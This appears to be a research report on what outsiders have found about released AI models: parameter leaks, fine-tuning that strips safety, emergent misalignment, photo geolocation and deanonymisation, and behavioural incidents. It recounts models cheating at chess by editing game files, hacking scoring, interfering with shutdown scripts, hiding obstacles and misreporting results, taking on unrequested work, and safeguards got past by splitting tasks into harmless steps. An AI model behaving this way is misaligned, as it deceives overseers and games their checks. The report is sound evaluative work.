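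OpenAI knew its models' dimensions but probably didn't know that its API revealed them, since it kept them secret and would have had little reason to knowingly let customers work one out for $200. This is one of the clearer cases of outsiders telling a developer something new, although the practical damage was small. The attack recovers one layer of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the rest.

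Scores can still leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports an experiment that used only the scores of the 20 most likely tokens, about as much as a standard API might show. From these, the researchers could often predict better than chance details of the input that the question hadn't asked about.

### Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

Companies sell fine-tuning so that customers can adapt a model to their own work, such as answering questions in a particular style. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API. Unless the company tests the copy automatically, nobody tests it before the customer receives it.

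Qi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. They studied Meta's open Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had recently opened to fine-tuning. As few as ten harmful examples weakened the safeguards. Ordinary datasets with no harmful content also weakened them, though less, so a well-meaning customer could make a model less safe without noticing.

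When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training examples for unsafe content. The result about harmless data was a bigger problem for screening, because such data contains no unsafe examples to filter out.

Outsiders see only which training jobs go through, so they can't easily tell how much the providers have improved their screening since then. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence. Both OpenAI and Google accepted training data made up of plot summaries and passages from novels, which a legitimate writing assistant might also need. Google's filter on the finished model's answers caught more. It still blocked many passages from copyrighted books after the fine-tuning, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. Checks on the output are probably the better defence, since they don't depend on guessing what a set of training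 examples will do.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reported a strange effect of fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers proposed that AI enslave humans, and others contained dangerous advice or praise for Nazi leaders. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in general.

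The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers had chosen these questions partly because they showed the effect well, and the rate was lower on a broader set that they had fixed in advance. Another AI model graded the answers.

A control model trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Another control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The model trained on that data stayed almost entirely normal. The misalignment apparently depended on the impression that the assistant was deceiving someone. A third model, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, complied with them far more often than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them, yet it gave fewer misaligned answers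 to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different problem from the loss of safeguards that Qi and colleagues had found.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with different data and models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises work that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. A very small adjustment to the weights was enough. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. This rate is not directly comparable with the 20% for GPT-4o, because the model, data and test all differed.

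In that study, the researchers also partly reversed the damage by identifying a direction in the original model's internal signals that corresponded to honesty and pushing the damaged model's signals that way as it answered. The misaligned rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. On a separate honesty test, the model did better than it had before the bad training. This technique requires access to a model's internals, which API customers don't have for GPT-4o. Outsiders have therefore had to study the causes of the effect mainly in open models, even though they found it in a closed one.

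Much about emergent misalignment remains unexplained. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but that some questions draw far worse answers than others. They could predict part of this pattern from how the model processed the questions before fine-tuning. If that result holds up, a developer might be able to estimate where a model is vulnerable before selling fine-tuning for it.

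Developers have since studied the effect themselves. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced it in GPT-4o largely to an internal pattern associated with morally questionable characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could realign a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) showed that a related effect can arise in the kind of training the company itself uses, not only when customers upload bad data. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

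Of the findings in these three areas, emergent misalignment probably taught developers the most. They already knew that models memorise text and that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and the parameter leak was easy to patch once reported. No developer is known to have tested for emergent misalignment before February 2025, though some may have done so without publishing the results. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released didn't behave this way, so it would be a little unfair to call this a failure of pre-release testing. But OpenAI also sold fine-tuning, and testing only the original model couldn't show how it would behave after a customer fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of bad code.

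## Photo geolocation and the identification of people by chatbots

Users can use some of a released model's abilities without an attack or fine-tuning. One is geolocation, or working out where someone took a photograph, which requires only uploading the photo and asking. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* explained that the model could crop, zoom and rotate a picture and search the web while reasoning. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got Mind-Blowing Computer Vision Powers Like In The Movies* described a launch demonstration in which OpenAI gave o3 a photo shot through a window and asked which films had been made there. To answer, the model first had to identify the place. Two days after the release, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had correctly placed five of a journalist's eight photos.

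### The informal tests

Interest grew later that month, when the journalist Kelsey Piper posted a picture of a nondescript beach that o3 had identified as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The model's explanation mentioned tan sand, medium surf and a grey winter sky, which would fit many beaches. Piper had used a very long prompt, which she built up by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the error.

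Scott Alexander borrowed her prompt and tried to find pictures that o3 couldn't place. He described the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, named after a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. One of his pictures came from Street View, and the rest were old personal photos that had never been online.

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
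|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 180 km off when pressed for a point |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct |
| College dorm room | Northern California | Ohio, though it dated the photo correctly |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of a brown river | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
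| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander concluded that o3 really could work out where a photo was taken. The Nepal photo is good evidence for that, but o3 missed four of the six photos. He had chosen most of them to be nearly impossible, so his test can't show how often o3 would correctly locate an ordinary holiday photo.

Simon Willison tested o3 on a photo of a more ordinary scene, a house and some hills near his home in El Granada, California. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) reports that o3 spent nearly seven minutes cropping and zooming, then guessed Cambria, about 320 km away, with El Granada as its second guess.

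### Other ways to get the right answer

That second guess is less impressive than it looks, because Willison later found that o3 had access to his location in Half Moon Bay, the next town. He had already turned off ChatGPT's memory of his past conversations, which it would otherwise have used as a clue. He then tried photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of kilometres away, and o3 still gave convincing answers. These two photos are better evidence than the original test. Most of Alexander's pictures were also from far away, so they avoided the same problem.

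Phones often store GPS coordinates in a photo's hidden metadata, known as EXIF. A model that can run code can read these coordinates, and one user reported that o3 did so and then gave a false account of it. Alexander and Willison removed the metadata by taking screenshots. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, planted false coordinates instead. Willison (2025) reported that o3 detected that coordinates in Bangkok didn't match a scene from the Andes.

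Patterson also played o3 over five rounds and narrowly lost. Web search probably helped the model in one round, when it found a website that named the town. But according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson found that the model was still very capable in rounds where it didn't search. Alexander thought the contest was too easy to reveal much, since about half the scenes contained signs with place names.

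Keeping a photo offline stops a model from having memorised that photo, but the model may still have memorised thousands of similar photos of a famous place. Many hikers photograph the trail to Everest Base Camp, and one of Alexander's readers pointed out that a flag planted among high, bare rocks already suggests Everest. Another reader ran ten photos through o3 with the metadata removed and published every result, which Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reprinted. Four guesses, mostly for photos of tourist sights, were within about 3 km of the correct location. Three were 230 to 760 km off, and three were at least 3,800 km off, including a photo from Illinois that o3 placed in Japan. The median error was about 255 km. Other readers got poor results with photos from Siberia and Kyrgyzstan.

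People who saw only Piper's beach example would have expected much better results, because correct guesses spread more easily than wrong ones. The model's explanations of its guesses don't help much in separating skill from luck. *GeoRC* (2026) compared such explanations with the reasoning of champion GeoGuessr players and found that models often described details that weren't in the picture, or rationalised a guess they had already made.

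### Controlled tests

Several testers have since used larger sets of photos and also recorded the wrong guesses. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used staged everyday scenes, including selfies and private homes. The investigative group Bellingcat, which often locates photos for its reporting, used its staff's holiday pictures, and GIJN republished the results in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. A year after Piper's post, Goedecke tested whether her prompt made any difference (*The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*). The most recent comparison with experts is *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which let models look and move around in an offline copy of Street View.

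| Test | Photographs | Protection against memorised images | Model result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 500 from California | Researchers took them for the study | o3: median error 5.5 km | Non-experts: median error 37 km |
| Bellingcat, in GIJN | 20 from around the world | Own photos, minus five already published | Google AI Mode ranked first of 24 | None |
| Goedecke | 200 from public websites | None | o3: median error 83 km | None |
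| Mao and colleagues | 122 Street View locations | Compared broadcast championship rounds with newly chosen places | Claude Opus 4.8: 207 km on championship rounds | Championship finalists: 70 km |

The 5.5 km figure makes o3 look more accurate than it is, because all the photos came from one heavily photographed state and the figure covers only the 81% of photos for which the model gave a usable address. GPT-4o had a median error of just 0.4 km, but it answered for only 13% of photos, presumably the easiest ones. A fairer measure is the share of all photos that a model placed within 564 metres, which California privacy law treats as a precise location. That share was 15% for o3, 17% for GPT-5 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 6% for the 268 non-experts. These models are clearly better than untrained people at finding an address, but they usually fail.

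The distances in the last row of the table are conversions from GeoGuessr points:

points = 5,000 × e^(−d/1,492)

Here d is the error in kilometres. A guess about 1,030 km off still earns half the points, so one very large error matters much less than it would in an average of distances. The comparison with the finalists is also uneven. The finalists had one minute and a map, and Mao and colleagues counted only the better of two players' guesses in each round. The models had no map but could take up to 40 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did better when it couldn't move, with a score equivalent to an error of about 110 km, so part of its deficit came from how it used those steps.

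Nineteen of the 23 models did better on the newly chosen places than on the championship rounds, so memorised broadcasts don't seem to explain the scores. Web search isn't the main explanation either. It improved the scores of 7 of the 13 models tested with it on championship rounds, but only 4 on the new places. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score with search, largely because it stopped declining to answer.

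Nearly half of all championship attempts in this benchmark scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on the new places overall but 4,324 on the ones it answered, so its low ranking could be mistaken for poor knowledge of geography. The benchmark also left out GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the strongest current models have caught up with champions.

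Goedecke found no benefit from Piper's prompt. o3's median error was 83 km with a plain instruction and 102 km with hers, and the number of guesses within 25 km was almost identical. Some of his photos may have been in the training data, but that affects both prompts equally. His result weakens Alexander's argument that o3 would have beaten Patterson more easily with Piper's prompt.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's later models are worse than o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Goedecke measured median errors of about 160 km for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, roughly twice o3's. Bellingcat found GPT-5 considerably worse than o4-mini at its high setting. But in California, GPT-5 had a slightly smaller median error than o3. One of Alexander's readers suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr because the answers are easy to check. If so, OpenAI may have given later models less of that training.

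### Identifying people from what they write

Text can also reveal who wrote it. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer personal attributes such as a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered through online posts. Enough of these details together can identify someone, though knowing only that they are a nurse in Leeds would not. Models with web search can now also look for a named person who fits the details.

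On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published research. An AI agent searched for papers matching each description and found the right one in six cases. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost under $0.50. Li got around the model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps.

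Li notified Anthropic a day after the data came out and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January it had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing else. Yet the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", so they could reasonably have expected a privacy safeguard.

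In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used the same data without splitting up the task and identified nine of 33 scientists, as far as they could verify by hand. One of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, works at Anthropic. They also ran a test with known answers on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, and an agent searched the web for the person. The agent identified 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

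These users hadn't tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same in harder cases, which would sharply reduce the proportion of names that are correct. If an attacker ran the agent on 1,000 accounts and only 100 belonged to people it had a real chance of finding, then at the same rates it would name 67 people correctly and about 74 incorrectly, so more than half of the names would be wrong.

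An attacker can avoid many wrong guesses by using only those the model gives with high confidence. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. For the six strongest setups with web search, 18–45% of all guesses were correct, compared with 89–97% of high-confidence guesses. The best setup identified 48% of the people. Three models identified 15–28% with search switched off, so some of the risk comes from information learned in training.

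The 48% applies to people Wen and Li selected for having informative public web pages. When they tried all of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is probably an underestimate, because nobody outside Anthropic has a participant list to check against, but it is a much better guide to the risk for an ordinary interviewee.

### What OpenAI had disclosed

At least 18 months before releasing o3, OpenAI knew that its models could work out where a photo was taken. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covered the version of GPT-4 that could read images, reported tests of this ability and warned that it could expose people who didn't want to be found. The card added that the model generally couldn't narrow the location down further than the city. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse to identify people in photos, and the model refused more than 98% of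 the time.

OpenAI (2025) again tested whether its model would name a person in a photo, and o3 refused all ordinary requests and 95% of adversarial ones. The other test in that section covered unjustified inferences, such as guessing someone's job from their appearance. Neither measured how precisely o3 could locate a photo. Privacy was also not among the three categories of severe risk that OpenAI tracked before launch: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

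The basic ability therefore belongs under "disclosed" in the five classes used earlier, especially as OpenAI demonstrated it at launch. The precision is harder to classify. A model that can place about one photo in seven within 564 metres is a more serious threat to someone hiding from a stalker than one that can name the city, and OpenAI's 2023 card described only the ability to name the city. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI measured this precision for o3 and left it out.

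Much of the improvement may also have come before o3. TechSpot reported that in TechCrunch's tests, GPT-4o gave the same answer as o3 more often than not, and did so faster. Luo and colleagues told a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to go through the visual clues before answering. It then gave an address for 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered, with a median error of 15.5 km. Users may have noticed the ability in April 2025 partly because they could watch o3 zoom in on licence plates.

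### Cheaper searches and weak protections

Both skills existed before chatbots. GeoGuessr champions were already extraordinarily good at locating photos, and Pigeon, a specialised AI system from 2023, outperformed the best of them, according to its developers. Investigators could also identify anonymous writers, given enough time. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models threaten privacy mainly by making this cheap, since they use clues that a skilled investigator would recognise.

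The prices support that argument. In April 2025, anyone with a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription could use o3. Goedecke's comparison of prompts cost about $15 for 400 guesses, or less than 4 cents each. Even at $4 a profile, Lermen's agent could search for 1,000 people for $4,000. Someone who was safe because nobody would spend hours looking for them may no longer be safe, even if the model is worse than an expert. A pre-release test that measures only whether a model exceeds human ability would miss this change.

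When TechCrunch asked about the risk, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's models refuse requests for private or sensitive information and that visual reasoning could help with accessibility and emergency response. Those refusals evidently didn't cover most questions about places, because o3 answered for four-fifths of the photos Luo and colleagues tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered for fewer than a quarter. But when the researchers asked for the clues first, Opus 4 answered for 94% of the photos it had left unanswered and Sonnet 4 for 85%, though less precisely. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* points to unresolved questions about who is legally accountable when a model reveals someone's location.

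Removing a photo's metadata leaves everything visible in the picture. Blurring the obvious clues gave limited protection in Luo and colleagues' tests because the models used other clues. For text, Wen and Li masked names and other specific terms in a sample of interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85% of them. Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, halving the average success rate, but it also makes the data less useful to researchers.

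The most effective measure tested was an instruction in the system prompt to protect privacy, which cut the success rate from 75% to 22%. Even then, in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search. The instruction also doesn't protect against attackers who write their own system prompt, as API customers can, or who download an open model. Two of the five strongest setups in the study used open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

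## Behaviour that users and outside researchers reported

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a behavioural finding, which concerns what a model tends to do without being asked. A jailbreak shows what an attacker can make a model do, and correctly identifying where a photo was taken shows what a model can do. Customers often notice behavioural tendencies in ordinary use, without any special skill, but showing that a tendency is real takes more work.

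A model's output is partly random, so one strange conversation shows only that the behaviour is possible. If a tester runs a prompt once and sees the behaviour, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 2.5% to 100%. Repeated runs narrow that range, and varying the wording shows whether the behaviour depends on one phrase. A control condition keeps everything the same except the suspected cause. For example, the emergent misalignment experiments included a second model trained on secure code. Testers should also publish full transcripts so readers can see what someone typed before the odd behaviour.

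Repeated runs and a control don't always settle whether a reported behaviour is real. In December 2023 users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task hundreds of times, telling it that the month was either May or December. The December answers were about 5% shorter, and Lynch calculated that this was very unlikely to be due to chance. Ian Arawjo, who researches how people test language models, repeated the experiment with 80 answers and found no significant difference. A sample that small could easily miss a 5% effect, so the idea was neither confirmed nor refuted.

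### Bing's chatbot in long conversations

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. A week later Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours. He asked about its hidden "shadow self", and it wrote that it wanted to be free of its rules. It then gave its name as Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. When Roose changed the subject to buying a garden rake, it gave him shopping advice and then went back to declaring its love. Roose had steered it towards dark fantasies but not romance, which readers could check because the Times printed the whole transcript.

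Microsoft had already acknowledged on 15 February that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company hadn't intended. It said that long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to copy the user's tone. This is plausible, because the model's input includes the earlier conversation, and after an hour of emotional talk most of that input is emotional.

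On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it relaxed them further over the following months. Reports of bizarre conversations became much rarer, which supports Microsoft's explanation that long conversations caused them, though the company may have changed other things too. Length can't explain every case. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found his posts through a web search and, within a few messages, wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him.

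Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to believe, since a tester only had to keep talking to the chatbot. Microsoft had also been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user complained about it on the company's support forum. The chatbot had insulted the user and written that nobody would believe a complaint. Microsoft therefore had a description of the problem about 11 weeks before the launch, but the post doesn't show whether anyone responsible for the chatbot read it. This puts the episode between "missed" and "known but undisclosed".

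### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this on the first attempt with a new account. He asked whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, searched Musk's posts on X for related words and answered "Israel". Willison would have seen only that answer if Grok 4 did not display its searches and a version of its reasoning.

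The data scientist Jeremy Howard, who first documented the behaviour, found that 54 of the 64 citations in one of Grok's answers on the same conflict were about Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that TechCrunch then reproduced the searches on several other topics.

The behaviour did not occur every time. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments, although the prompt asked for one word. This served as a rough control. The topic stayed the same, so the request for the model's own opinion probably triggered the behaviour.

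Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and found no instruction to follow Musk, which would have been the obvious explanation. The prompt called for sources representing all sides of a controversy. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its own because it associated itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk. Four days later xAI gave almost the same explanation. xAI's agreement doesn't prove the explanation, since the company had good reason to prefer an innocent one, but Willison had reached it independently.

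To stop the searches, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It published the change. xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card and said in its statement that it had spotted the problem recently, so this finding probably belongs under "missed".

### The antisemitic posts of the same week

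On 8 July, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok's automated account on X praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". The company later traced the posts to an update to the account's software that was live for about 16 hours. The update brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering and another not to worry about offending people. If that explanation is right, the problem arose after Grok 3's original release, so testing the model before then could not have found it, but testing the update could have.

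Outsiders had blamed a different instruction, in which xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The line was in the system prompt that xAI published. xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but Willison found it in Grok 4's on 11 July. Outsiders could not rerun the account as it had been on 8 July, so they had to rely on xAI to say which instructions mattered.

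The posts also caused a new fault in Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) recorded the fix, an instruction to distrust outside sources on questions about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in those cases. In von Hagen's exchange with Bing, the model had also retrieved online material about itself. Developers can't fully test for this before launch, because much of what people will write about a model doesn't exist yet.

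### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X found that they could reply to someone's photograph and have Grok's account edit it to undress the person, usually by asking for a bikini. Users asked for these images, so this isn't purely a finding about Grok's behaviour. But they didn't need a jailbreak, and Grok posted the results publicly, where anyone could count them.

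| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Public requests over ten minutes on 2 January 2026 | 102 requests for bikini edits, with full compliance in at least 21 |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Grok's posts over 24 hours on 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| New York Times | 4.4 million images over nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
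| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | A sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images over 11 days | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million |

The last three counts work out to about 6,700, 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour, which is fairly close given that the groups used different definitions and dates. CCDH, a campaign group, included men and children, which partly explains its higher figure. It also estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children. It based this estimate on 101 images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH did not examine the requests, so its total of 3 million includes images of invented people and of people who had agreed to them.

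On 9 January, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. On 14 January it announced that it would stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok's separate chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests, which is the best evidence that xAI could have prevented the problem.

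Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both asked whether X had properly assessed the risks before it introduced the new features. The company had a warning in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge used the "spicy" setting of xAI's video generator to animate a picture of Taylor Swift and got a topless video without asking for nudity.

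### Cheating at chess

The cases so far began with people using a product. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, instead built a situation in which a model might misbehave and counted how often it did (Bondarenko et al., *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). The researchers gave each model access to a computer and told it to win a game of chess against Stockfish, an engine that no language model of the time could beat fairly. The model entered its moves by typing commands, but it could also use commands to read and change the files that stored the game.

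OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 45 of 122 chess games, or 37%, and won seven of them by cheating. In some games it rewrote the file that recorded the positions of the pieces to give itself a winning position. DeepSeek's R1 tried to cheat in 11 of 74 games. Given the number of games, the true rates could plausibly be 29–46% for o1-preview and 8–25% for R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

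Palisade had first announced the result in December 2024, when o1-preview cheated in all five early runs. If the true rate had been 37%, that would have happened less than 1% of the time. Either the set-up or the model had probably changed, and OpenAI could have updated the model without telling anyone.

Critics objected that the prompt told the model it had to win but not that it had to play fairly, and that it mentioned the opponent was powerful. A person given those instructions and access to the game's files might reasonably treat the task as a hacking puzzle. Palisade replied that it had avoided nudging the models towards cheating, and that the older models had played normally with the same prompt. This control shows that reasoning models behaved differently, but it can't show whether they understood that they were breaking a rule.

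In June 2025, METR tested o3 on programming tasks that were meant to measure its ability and involved no unbeatable opponent. The model exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of runs in one set of tasks and in under 1% in a broader set. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. So the tendency wasn't limited to Palisade's puzzle, though its frequency varied widely with the task. A similar argument about ambiguous instructions followed Palisade's shutdown tests, in which some models interfered with a script meant to turn them off.

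### Complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra

By late 2026, many users were delegating whole pieces of work to models, and complaints increasingly concerned how a model did a job. In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

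In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. But the researchers had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try.

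Epoch repeated the test in November with the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two led Epoch's index of general capabilities, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither they nor the other four models met the employee standard.

In the October test, GPT-6 Astra also ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A score alone would not show this behaviour. A customer who read only the report would have believed something false about the models, and this kind of error is harder to notice than an unfinished chart.

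OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to it in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, most of them negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. It also tended to expand tasks beyond the request and seemed to aim at whatever an AI grader would reward.

OpenAI had disclosed some related problems at launch. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which covers whether a model reports that something stopped it from doing its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. The two models did about equally well on most other alignment tests. In its launch announcement,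 OpenAI gave a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and said extra instructions in its coding product substantially reduced the omissions.

A user who in late November caught the model concealing a missing file had therefore found something OpenAI had already disclosed. Epoch's example differs slightly, because it involved the earlier model and there is no sign that Astra recognised its mistake and hid it.

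The most common complaint, that the model misunderstands users, matches the card less well, since it doesn't appear in any of the main findings that Mowshowitz quotes. The closest thing to a disclosure came from Sam Altman, who wrote at launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". Altman evidently knew that something was wrong, but a customer who read that phrase would hardly expect the model to take on work nobody requested. The card's statement that alignment was mostly unchanged is compatible with the complaints if GPT-6 Astra already had the same faults, or if OpenAI's tests didn't measure them. The second explanation seems more likely for the misunderstandings, because Mowshowitz described them as an old problem that had seemed to be over and had now returned.

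A benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis was much more favourable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks. It scored 37.6% in the alignment category, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2, largely because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Both the complaints and the benchmark results could be accurate, because benchmark tasks usually have clear requirements, and Mowshowitz also found the model very useful when the user had left little to its judgement. Kan and colleagues rated it poorly at software engineering, and this weakness may have added to the complaints, since programmers are among the heaviest users of these models.

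### Anecdotes and contrived set-ups

Some researchers think the field accepts this kind of evidence too easily. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI compared studies of scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had reported striking moments, often without controls, and described the animals in human terms. Summerfield and colleagues found the same habits in much of the work on AI scheming.

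The objection is much stronger for some of these cases than for others. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions are the best replicated, because several people reproduced them within days and xAI confirmed them. The findings on sexualised images were also replicated, through several separate counts and a direct test against competing products. Bing's behaviour and the antisemitic posts are also beyond serious doubt, since many people saw them and the companies admitted them. But nobody could repeat them once the companies had changed the software, so the explanations of what caused them rest mostly on the developers' word.

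The cheating rate of five out of five in Palisade's early chess tests did not last, but reasoning models also cheated on METR's quite different tasks. A contrived set-up like Palisade's can show that a tendency exists, but it's a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer will encounter it.

The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra have the least support. They come from people who chose to post, with no count of satisfied users and no control. Anyone with API access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could test the complaints by giving both models the same few hundred ordinary requests, several times each. People who don't know which model wrote each answer could then judge whether it did what the user wanted.

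## What API design lets outside researchers measure

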